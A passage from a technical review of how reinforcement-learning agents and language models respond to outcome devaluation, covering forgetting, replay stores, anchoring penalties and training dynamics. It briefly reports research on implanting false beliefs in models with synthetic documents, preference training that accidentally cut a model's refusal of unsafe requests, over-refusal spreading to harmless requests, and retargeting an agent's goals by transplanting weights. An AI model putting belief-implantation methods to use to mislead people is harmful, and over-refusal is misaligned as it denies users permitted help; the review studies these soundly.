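This makes a failure hard to interpret. The agent with the full store may be acting for the sake of the outcome, in the sense that devaluation tests, but be wrong about what the outcome is worth. In that case, as in a rat experiment, the devaluation hasn't worked yet. Wan and colleagues looked at predicted reward, which is equivalent to checking whether the rat still eats the pellets.

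It also forces the experimenter to choose between a large store, which retains the old reward at T1, and a small one, which lets the network forget T2. Waiting does not help, because a store that discards its oldest contents first will lose the useful memories of T2 along with the misleading ones of T1.

### Why a linear agent passes and a neural one does not

Wan and colleagues did build one agent that passed on a harder task. It was a modified version of linear Dyna, a form of Dyna without neural networks. They ran it on Mountain Car with up to half of all actions replaced by random ones, and in the second phase its return was close to the best possible at every level of randomness.

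It avoids all four failure modes:

- It plans from states drawn at random from a list of those it has visited, so it revises values outside the zone. The original linear Dyna planned from artificial inputs that corresponded to no real state, and it failed.
- Its model predicts one step ahead, so the predictions don't depend on the policy.
- It learns the model from each new experience as it comes and never trains it on old rewards. The list used for planning contains states but no rewards, and a state remains a valid starting point whatever T1 pays.
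- It describes each state by a handful of features out of a very large number. A correction at T1 changes only the predictions for states that share some of those features, and T2 shares practically none.

Neural networks lack the last property. When the researchers replaced the linear parts with networks, learning at T1 disturbed predictions everywhere, so the agent needed a store of old experience to protect them, which brought back the dilemma. The researchers tried different store sizes and tried drawing half of each training batch from rewarded experiences, but even the best combination produced an inferior policy. With still longer training in the second phase, the network forgot the reward at T2 entirely.

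### Forgetting only what has changed

The obvious remedy is to delete old experiences of T1 and keep everything else. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) did this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, without telling the agent where the change was. When a new experience arrives, their replay buffer deletes the oldest one from nearby states if it already holds enough of them. An agent confined to the zone around T1 soon replaces its old experiences of T1 but keeps those of T2, because it gathers no new ones near T2.

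To measure what is nearby, the agent first explores at random and trains a small network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. It then keeps this network fixed.

With this store, a neural version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and on a small grid world presented as images. PlaNet passed on Reacher, and DreamerV2 passed on both Reacher and a version of it where the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, and its predictions elsewhere stayed accurate enough to guide it to T2. The same agents failed with an ordinary store. The new store was also much smaller. On Mountain Car, it ended with about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary store.

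In the grid world, two agents with large ordinary stores reached near-optimal performance early in the second phase, while new experiences of T1 outnumbered the old ones and some memories of T2 survived, but then lost it again. A devaluation test at that point would have found the agents sensitive to the outcome, but a later test would not have. Testing a network only once, at the end of retraining, therefore risks mistaking a temporary state for a lasting property of the agent.

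Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found another way to pass the test, which divides up the model as well as the stored experience. Their agent groups states by the reward they bring and gives each group its own reward predictor. When the agent meets an unexpected reward, it clears the stored experience for that group, freezes the rest of the model and retrains that one predictor. Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all passed this way and adapted much faster than with local forgetting. Alver and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the rewards noisy and the zone around T1 slippery.

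In every run the agent settled on three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. This division is ideal for LoCA, where exactly one of the groups changes. It would help less in an environment where many unrelated outcomes gave the same reward, or where reward varied smoothly. Local forgetting assumes less, but Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They changed only rewards, random exploration was enough to cover their environments, and in Reacher the agent needed only about 25 actions to reach a target.

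All these neural agents kept replaying experience from outside the zone during the second phase, so their training data still included the earlier steps towards T1. The replayed experience contained nothing about the new reward, so switching to T2 still required combining the two. The passes are therefore evidence about networks that keep training on the route while the outcome changes. Fine-tuning a network on the outcome alone is closer to Wan and colleagues' condition with the cleared store, in which both agents failed.

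### Changed rewards and changed dynamics

Much of the recent work on world models under change is about changes in how the world responds to actions. When a robot's motor weakens, for example, the same command has a different effect almost everywhere, and a large part of the agent's old experience becomes misleading at once. Devaluation instead changes what an outcome is worth, while the same actions still lead to it.

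Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, studied this with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, on a simulated walking robot. When the agent's error in predicting the next state jumps, it cuts its store to the latest 10,000 experiences and keeps all its networks. After gravity doubled, the average return settled at 459, against 256 for an agent that kept everything. After the motors lost half their strength, the figures were 467 and 173. With a milder increase in gravity, though, discarding old experience made the return level off at about 716 instead of recovering to about 900. The main comparisons used only three runs per condition, but the gaps are large.

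Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at when forgetting helps. The table shows DreamerV3's average return over five runs on the walking task with three kinds of store. The "varied" store is designed to keep a broad range of past experience.

| What happened to the robot | Keep everything | Keep the latest 10,000 | Keep a varied store |
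|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternately weak and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

They also tried giving less weight to old experiences that the current model predicted badly. This did about as well as keeping everything, so a large prediction error is apparently not enough to identify which experiences are out of date.

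Their paper includes a simple calculation that helps to explain the LoCA results too. Suppose an agent is estimating a single number from *n*ₒ old observations and *n*_f fresh ones, each with noise of variance σ², and the old observations are off by an amount *M*. The best weight to put on the old data is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/nₒ + σ²/n_f)

At T1 the old reward is off by 3. With 100 observations of each kind and a variance of 1, β is 0.01 / (9 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.1%, so the agent should ignore the old data almost completely. At T2 it has no fresh observations. β approaches 1 as *n*_f approaches zero, so the agent should rely entirely on the old data. No single rule based on the data's age can produce both results. Local forgetting comes close because it in effect decides separately for each part of the environment.

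Yang's agent would probably fail a LoCA test for this reason. Changing the reward doesn't change how the world moves, so it might not trigger the alarm. If it did, the agent would discard its memories of T2 along with those of T1. *ARROW* (2026), another modification of DreamerV3, has the opposite problem. To preserve old skills, it combines a store of recent experience with a random sample of the agent's whole history, and that sample would keep supplying visits to T1 that gave a reward of 4. These are predictions from how the stores work, and neither agent was designed with devaluation in mind.

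Some apparent failures to adapt occur because the agent rarely encounters the change, not because of the store or the model. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, changed the rules of small grid worlds while agents continued to train in them. DreamerV2 adapted when a different key began to open a door and when harmless lava became harmful. But when harmful lava became safe and opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 never found it. An agent that has learned to avoid lava gets few chances to discover that the lava has changed. LoCA rules out this explanation by placing the agent next to the altered reward.

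### Where current agents stand

As of late 2026, no published study seems to show an unmodified deep reinforcement-learning agent passing a LoCA test. The neural agents that have passed all had a purpose-built store or model, and they passed on small tasks in which one reward changed. The studies of DreamerV3 under altered gravity and weakened motors do not show that an unmodified agent can pass, because those agents kept acting throughout the changed environment and could relearn their routes directly.

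In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the LoCA failures that learning a model and planning with it do not guarantee selective revision, which is updating what has changed while keeping what is still true. They regard that ability as unproven in agents that learn continually. They also caution that LoCA is a narrow test, with one reward change and an environment that resets after every episode.

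Even an accurate world model might not be enough for an agent like Dreamer to change course. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) found that the agent's policy network can lose an old skill while the world model still predicts the old rewards correctly. Old values can also persist through new training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained towards one goal and then another still valued features of the first, even when those features played no part in the second. This is only indirect evidence about devaluation, since training towards a new goal is not the same as making the old one worthless. Still, it is another reason not to expect a network to drop an old target just because it was later trained on something else.

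## How can forgetting imitate or hide the effect of devaluation?

The second phase of weight-update devaluation trains the network only at the outcome, but it changes weights that the network also uses at the doors. If the training data included the doors, later training steps would correct the resulting errors there, but the experimenter has to leave the doors out, so the errors remain.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, calculated this side effect for a very simple network that stores facts. Each fact has an input pattern **k**, which the network turns into a hidden state **h** before reading off the answer. While the network trains on *n* new facts, the hidden state of an old fact *a* changes at the rate

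d**h**ₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ (**k**_b · **k**ₐ) **δ**_b

The sum runs over the new facts *b*, and **δ**_b is each fact's error signal. The product **k**_b · **k**ₐ measures how much the two inputs overlap, from 0 for unrelated inputs to 1 for identical ones. An old fact that overlaps by 0.3 with every new fact receives 30% of their average correction, even though that correction is unrelated to it. A door and an outcome in the same building rarely have an overlap of exactly 0.

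### Two opposite errors

If the agent forgets how to go through the left door, it does A less often and looks sensitive to devaluation. If it forgets that A leads to X but keeps a stored tendency to go left, it continues to do A and looks habitual, even if it went left to get X before the second phase.

Forgetting the value of the alternative can also make the agent keep choosing A after devaluation. Suppose both doors are open, the experimenter cuts the reward at X from 1 to 0.2, and Y is still worth 0.6. A should now be worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent should go right. But if training at X has also lowered the network's estimate of Y to 0.1, the agent values B at only 0.09 and goes left. It has used the link and the new value of X correctly, but an experimenter who looked only at its choices would call it insensitive to devaluation.

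When only one door is open at a time, the same damage makes the selective drop smaller. If A falls from 90 trials in 100 to 40 because X lost its value, and B falls from 90 to 45 because the network forgot Y's value, the selective drop is only 50 − 45 = 5 trials in 100.

Forgetting can also produce a selective drop when nothing has been devalued. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on two groups of invented people. The groups differed only in which half of the possible answers their home towns, employers and other details came from. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on new people whose details all came from the second group's half. Recall of the second group stayed mostly intact, while recall of the first collapsed. If the groups had been two matched actions, the experimenter would have recorded a large selective drop without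 devaluing anything. Comparing A with B controls for forgetting only if forgetting affects both about equally, which is one reason to add sham training.

### Close and far states

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem of forgetting in fine-tuned agents in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task's states into close ones, which the agent visits from the start of fine-tuning, and far ones, which it reaches only after it has learned to get past the close ones. An agent that is already skilled in the far states before fine-tuning loses that skill while it trains on the close ones.

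In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The agent could already do the last two stages. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot them while learning the first two and ended up no better than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, which keeps training the agent to match the old policy's choices in stored old states, it completed all four stages 80% of the time.

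The same problem occurred in the dungeon game NetHack, with an agent that was slightly worse than the expert it had learned from. The agent rarely left the first level, so the deeper levels were its far states. It scored about 5,000 points before fine-tuning and got worse with ordinary fine-tuning, but scored over 10,000 when the researchers added a method for retaining old skills.

In weight-update devaluation, X is the close state, because the second phase starts there, and the doors are far. Forgetting is a worse problem here than in these experiments, because their agents could eventually reach the far states again and relearn, whereas an agent in the second phase returns to the doors only after the experimenter has frozen its weights.

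Wołczyk and colleagues also found that slight forgetting can look severe. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the success rate on the last robot stage had dropped to 0, although the policy still gave high probability to the correct actions in some states. If A takes many steps, damage to one step can reduce its frequency to zero. The experimenter should therefore record the probability of each step as well as whether the agent reaches the outcome.

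### Keeping the knowledge and losing the behaviour

Nijjer's DreamerV3-type agent learned four small gridworld tasks in sequence and kept all its earlier experience for replay. Its policy network (the actor) lost an old skill, while its world model kept the old rewards. On one of the tasks, the average return ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs, all below the pass mark of 0.6.

Nijjer measured how much of this task the world model retained by comparing its average predicted reward at steps that had earned a reward with that at steps that had not. The retention ratio is the final gap between these predictions divided by the gap just after the agent had learned the task, so 1 means no loss. The ratios were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01.

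Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor, on imagined episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning restored the lost skill in 0 of 3 runs, but training the actor to copy the best quarter of its own imagined attempts restored it in 3 of 3, with no new experience of the task. So the world model still contained the information the actor needed.

A devaluation test measures only the actor's choices. An agent's world model could correctly predict that the left door leads to X and that X is now worthless, while the actor still goes left because it has not yet adjusted. The agent could also stop going left because its actor has forgotten how. The evidence is limited, with three runs per condition on small gridworlds, and it applies only to agents that keep replaying old experience. When Nijjer removed replay, the world model's representations changed so much that even a frozen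 actor could no longer use them.

Robot models show a similar split. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a model that predicts both video and robot actions and fine-tuned it on ten tasks in turn, without replay. On old tasks, the model kept only 8% of its original success rate when it produced actions from real video, but 78% of its original score when it predicted video from given actions. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the video score is logarithmic. If the model began at 30 decibels, keeping 78% would mean a squared error about 4.6 times as large.

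### Does the training method matter?

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for a language model by supervised fine-tuning on documents or by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Several studies have found that training on the model's current outputs, called on-policy training, causes less forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

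KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the old and new models give to answer *y*. In a small image-classification experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training forgets less because it reweights answers the model already gives, and so tends to stay close to the original model. In the small experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. In most of their comparisons, reinforcement learning retained old abilities about equally well with and without an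 explicit KL penalty.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this explanation. They repeated several of the earlier comparisons and found that supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when they lowered the learning rate and batch size. In one case, this lowered performance on the new task by about 1 percentage point but preserved about 9 points of old ability. They mostly compared supervised fine-tuning with an on-policy form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the correct answer. The two methods had similar results on science and tool use. On bar-exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points of old ability, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Poor settings seem to do less harm in on-policy training, but careful supervised fine-tuning can often match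 it.

How much a model forgets may also depend on the source of the training text. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot more widely than a Qwen model after both trained on answers written by a larger Qwen model. Devaluation documents written in a style far from the model's own could therefore cause more forgetting than their content alone would.

For a devaluation experiment, this favours a low learning rate, provided the model still learns that X is worthless. A good average on old benchmarks doesn't show that the model has kept the one link the test depends on, because it could lose that link and keep nearly all its other abilities. The format of the check also matters, because Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A model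 might correctly choose "the left door leads to X" and still be unable to act on it in a longer task.

### Hidden or erased

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) calls it spurious forgetting when performance drops but the knowledge is still in the network and can be recovered. This can happen quickly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French within 100 steps, but it kept its ability to use French text as context for longer.

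In the same group's experiments with an artificial grammar, suppressing a behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the underlying representations took time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. An experimenter who halves the rate and trains for twice as long should get the same change in behaviour, but the training will take up only half as large a fraction of the time needed to lose the representations. If this carries over to devaluation, long training at a high rate is the most likely way to destroy the action-outcome link.

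Hidden knowledge can also come back during the same training that hid it. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on facts about invented people. The model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, whose names hint at their makers, recall did not recover.

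In both cases, the researchers could restore most of the lost recall by removing from each weight update the one direction that accounted for the largest part of the change. Using this as a test for forgetting after devaluation could mislead, because the lower value of X might lie along the same direction. Removing that direction would then bring A back by undoing the devaluation.

### Retention methods and the anchoring trap

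The obvious precaution is to add a retention method to the second phase. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old behaviour:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new training, θᵢ* is the old value of weight *i*, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the old policy's output depends on that weight in a chosen set of situations. The method often does too little. In Fang and colleagues' simulated tasks, it raised the average final success rate from 12.5% to only 13.3%, while replaying real demonstrations raised it to 94.6%.

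An alternative is to penalise changes in the policy's output, as behavioural cloning does in Wołczyk and colleagues' version:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β E_{s∼S} [KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s))]

Here π* is the old policy, π_θ is the current one, β is the strength of the penalty, and E is an average over a set of states S, called the anchors. It is easy to choose S badly.

Suppose S includes the left door, where the old policy took A, going through the door, 90% of the time and stayed put otherwise. If the probability of A falls to 40%, the penalty at that state is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. The penalty is the same whether A became less likely because X lost its value or because the network forgot. Training at X gives no reward for changing what happens at the door, so a network with enough capacity can reduce its total loss by pushing A back to 90%. The experimenter would then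 find the agent insensitive to devaluation because the penalty had trained it to keep taking A.

| Where the penalty preserves old behaviour | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|
| At X | The network resists the devaluation itself |
| At the left door | A persists, whatever the network has learned about X |
| At the right door only | B survives and A does not, so forgetting looks like a selective drop |
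| On unrelated tasks | General skills survive, and A and B remain free to change |

Anchoring at X can happen by accident. The kickstarting method applies the KL penalty in the states the agent currently visits, and in the second phase the agent visits only X. Kickstarting was the best method in NetHack, but it failed completely on the robot tasks, where the agent needed to learn new behaviour in the close states.

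Both the anchors and the situations used to calculate Fᵢ should therefore come from unrelated tasks. For a language model, the experimenter could use text that the model generates. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a KL penalty on such text nearly eliminated forgetting unless the model was close to the limit of what it could store. The experimenter would have to filter out samples that describe the doors or X, since these would bring the trap back. Unrelated anchors don't guarantee that the action-outcome link survives, so the experimenter still has to check it.

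Nijjer's method of preserving old skills might let an agent rehearse going through the doors without preserving its preference for the left one. While the agent learns a new task, it keeps imagining episodes of the old ones, scores them with its current reward predictions, and trains its actor to copy the best. Once the world model had learned that X was worthless, imagined trips through the left door would score badly, so the actor would not be trained to copy them. This remains a prediction, because the rewards in Nijjer's tasks never changed.

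## When has the new training overwritten the action itself?

Overwriting is clearest when the devaluation data include the action. Suppose the experimenter lowers the reward at X but still starts every episode at the doors. The agent goes left and gets less reward than before, so training makes going left less likely. A network that had not learned where the left door leads would change in the same way, so the test would provide no evidence about the action-outcome link.

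### When the data include the action

Policy-gradient methods, a standard way of training networks by reward, move the weights in the direction

g = E[ Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took at step *t*, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The advantage, Âₜ, is how much better things went than expected, and E is an average over episodes. An action with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

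In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the model attempts a task several times. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose both doors are open, and X now gives a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 1. If four of eight attempts go left, to X, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so going left has an advantage of −1 and the update lowers A directly.

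Distance between A and X does not stop the training from changing A. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in a response (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*). In long tasks, one wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it (Zhang, 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic*). More precise credit assignment (working out which action caused a result) would make this worse, because A did cause the low reward and would receive more of the penalty.

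The standard procedure avoids this by starting every episode at X, which removes A from the sum. The agent then needs a choice at X, such as whether to collect the reward, because if every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and GRPO does not change the policy, however low that reward is.

If a language model needs to see the earlier part of the episode to make sense of X, the experimenter can use loss masking, which multiplies each token's term in the loss sum by 0 before X and by 1 afterwards. Training for agents that use search engines often keeps search results in the model's context but out of the loss in the same way.

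Masking is a weaker precaution than starting at X. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *EKLAV* that later tokens still draw on the network's internal representation of the masked ones, so training can change how the network processes the masked tokens. A masked token can also become a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two versions of a model that saw an invented token throughout part of their training. One version had the token masked from the loss, so it learned to respond to the token without learning to produce it. After later training on risky advice, this version was markedly safer than the other, for reasons that remain unclear. In a devaluation experiment, a masked trip through the left door followed by a penalty at X still puts the door and the penalty in the same text, so the network could learn something new about the door.

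### When the action only shares weights with the training

Leaving A out of the data does not keep it safe, because training at X still changes weights that A depends on. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of an untrained action *a* is approximately

Δ log π(a | s) ≈ η ∇ log π(a | s) · u

where **u** is the direction of the update and η is the learning rate. The dot is an inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.

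In a network with only two weights, the first might respond to the colour red and the second to doors in general. As in the earlier example, the corridor behind the left door has the same red walls as X. The experimenter offers A and B in separate prompts, so making the network less likely to choose one does not automatically make it more likely to choose the other. A's gradient is (1, 0.5) and B's is (0.2, 1). Training at X teaches the network to avoid red, with an update direction of (−0.8, 0) and a learning rate of 0.5.

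- For A, the change is 0.5 × (1 × −0.8 + 0.5 × 0) = −0.4. Its probability is multiplied by e^−0.4, or 0.67, a fall of about 33%.
- For B, the change is 0.5 × (0.2 × −0.8 + 1 × 0) = −0.08. Its probability is multiplied by 0.92, a fall of about 8%.

If the agent originally went through each door in 90 trials out of 100, it now goes through the left door in about 60 and the right door in about 83. That is a selective drop of 23 trials in 100 from a network that has learned nothing about where either door leads. (The approximation is rough for a step this large, but the direction of the result does not depend on that.)

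An experimenter can't isolate outcome-mediated change by measuring this overlap and subtracting it, because the same formula covers both outcome-mediated change and direct overwriting. An agent with a successor representation values A at 0.9 times the reward for X, so A's gradient has a component for the number that stores this reward. When training at X lowers that number, the formula correctly predicts that A's value will fall. We should therefore expect a large overlap on either explanation. The explanations differ in whether the shared weights represent the value of X or something incidental, like redness. Swapping which door leads to X, a control discussed later, helps to tell them apart.

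Forcing the update to be at right angles to A's gradient would not solve the problem, for the same reason that anchoring does not. To first order, it would hold A fixed regardless of what would otherwise have changed it.

### How much do unrelated inputs overlap?

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of one training example on another into three factors. With slightly changed notation, their formula is

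Δ log π(y | xₒ) ≈ −η N(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

Here xᵤ is the input the network trains on, yᵤ is the target answer and xₒ is some other input. G is the gap between the network's prediction and the target. K, computed from inner products of gradients, measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs. N keeps the probabilities at xₒ summing to 1. In weight-update devaluation, xᵤ is a prompt at X and xₒ is a prompt at the doors.

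Texts can be similar in this sense without being similar in meaning. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probabilities of many non-target answers. Rephrasings of the target became more likely at first, but so did random English sentences. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more likely too. When they measured how training on one type of answer affected the others, all the text written by ChatGPT counted as similar, whatever its topic. If one model writes both the devaluation documents and the test prompts, training on the documents could change responses to the prompts because the two share a style.

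Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extended this analysis to reinforcement learning. A language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute the probability of each next token. Across unrelated samples, the average cosine similarity of these features was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Tomihari shows that when features align like this, one component of the update boosts the rewarded token most in every context. If the token is penalised instead, the same component pushes it down most.

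In language models, this can produce a false selective drop simply because two choices share a word. Suppose the model collects the reward at X by answering "left" and goes through the left door by giving the same answer. Penalising "left" at X could make the model less likely to answer "left" at the doors, without affecting "right". The experimenter should use different words for the choices at X and at the doors.

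Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning interferes much less. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on maths, science, logic and code, then compared the weight changes. The changes for different subjects had a cosine similarity of about 0.00001 with reinforcement learning and 0.1 or more with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training on maths cut accuracy in logic from 31% to 15%, while accuracy in logic was 33% after reinforcement learning on maths.

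They attribute the low overlap to GRPO's advantages adding up to 0 within each group, which cancels whatever the gradients of all the attempts have in common and leaves only the differences between good and bad attempts. This is compatible with Tomihari's high feature similarities, which describe the inputs to the calculation and not the net update. The low overlap is another reason to prefer reinforcement learning for the second phase, but it was measured between maths and logic, which are much less closely related than a door and the room behind it. A tiny average similarity between whole updates also doesn't rule out a sizeable effect on one particular action.

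Agents that learn action values can be even less stable. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single update to a typical Atari-playing agent changed its preferred action in about 10% of all states. These changes also occur in states outside the training batch, so a few changed choices at the doors would mean very little with such agents.

### Penalising one response changes others

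Devaluation often involves penalising a response, such as accepting X, and this has side effects. Ren and Sutherland call the main one the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one response must raise the total probability of the rest, but most of the gain goes to whichever response was already most likely, and the others can become less likely.

Suppose that at X a model declines the reward 70% of the time, waits 20%, asks a question 8% and accepts 2%. Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. One training step of size 1 against accepting changes the four scores by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98. The probabilities become about 81%, 14%, 5% and 0.4%. Waiting and asking are both less likely than before, although only accepting was penalised.

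The effect is worst when the penalised response is already unlikely. This matters for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, often using answers the model did not write. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, almost every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, often including the preferred one. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. An experimenter who kept penalising acceptance of X long after the model had stopped accepting it would risk this kind of damage.

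The probability can even move to a response with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained probability. In a more realistic case, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem came mainly from training pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. So if devaluation training teaches a model to prefer "X is worthless" to "X is nearly worthless", the model might end up valuing X more.

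Using the model's own answers reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Deng and colleagues gave models one GRPO update on each maths question in a set, resetting the weights between questions. On some questions, the correct answers became only slightly more likely, or less likely, typically because the penalised answers were nearly correct and shared steps with them. Removing the penalties made the correct answers gain more probability on many questions, but it lowered average performance by 1.3% in one comparison, so the penalties have some benefit.

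Checking the effect of a single training example can miss spillover to other answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training step on one pair of answers had a negligible effect on unrelated answers, but that with many pairs, training on some pairs changed related answers in others. The experimenter should therefore measure side effects after the full second phase.

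Rewarding the model for declining X, in place of penalising it for accepting, would avoid the worst of the squeezing. But the habit of declining can also travel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to over-refusal, in which models that have learned to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. A model that has learned to decline X might decline to go through doors. (Narrow training can also change a model's character much more broadly, which is the subject of a later section.)

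### Transplanting a new objective

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* investigated whether fine-tuning an agent on a new objective changes what it aims for or only its reactions. The experiments used Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps to complete a range of achievements.

The researcher fine-tuned copies of the original agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each copy for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. A penalty kept the weight changes small. The researcher then copied only the most-changed weights back into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make it perform as well as the fine-tuned copy on the new objective.

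Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, and the sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped heavily. Transplanting the sets for two objectives at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

The researcher also looked for goals in the agent's internal activity. Simple classifiers trained on that activity, called linear probes, could predict what the agent would collect or craft next, but probes trained on the raw game observations did just as well. Steering the agent with the directions the probes found did not change what it pursued. The researcher concluded that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes that were partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-range planning.

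The transplant result shows that fine-tuning can redirect an agent by changing very few weights, so a small weight change is not evidence that training did not alter the actions directly. The result provides little evidence about whether changing an outcome's value changes the actions that lead to it, because the fine-tuning covered whole episodes. An agent rewarded for killing cows also practised finding and approaching them, and the policy gradient strengthened those actions directly.

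It is still unclear whether the transplanted weights evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal or just strengthen reactions such as hitting a nearby cow. The researcher calls the evidence inconclusive. The failed probes don't settle the question, since a network could represent goals in a form that linear probes miss. The negative result also doesn't hold for all agents. *Understanding and controlling a maze solving policy* found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the goal's location, and editing them could partly redirect the agent. But these channels represented the goal's location rather than its value, which is what devaluation changes.

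A version of the Craftax experiment closer to devaluation would start with an agent that hunts cows for reward. The second phase would always place the agent beside a cow and make the kill worthless, so the training data would contain no searching or approaching. If transplanting the resulting weights stopped the original hunter from crossing the map to look for cows, those weights might encode the outcome's value. If it only stopped the hunter from striking cows within reach, the training probably changed a reflex.

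## Do language models act on what they have been trained to believe about an outcome?

Training can make a language model believe that an outcome is bad, but it is much less certain that the model will then avoid an action that leads to it. To avoid a door because it leads to a bad outcome, the model has to learn that the outcome is bad, recall that the door leads to it, and combine the two facts when it chooses. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Models often fail to combine two trained facts, at least when they have to answer without first reasoning in writing.

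### Learning that the outcome is bad

The best-tested way to implant a belief is synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and the experimenter fine-tunes another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each.

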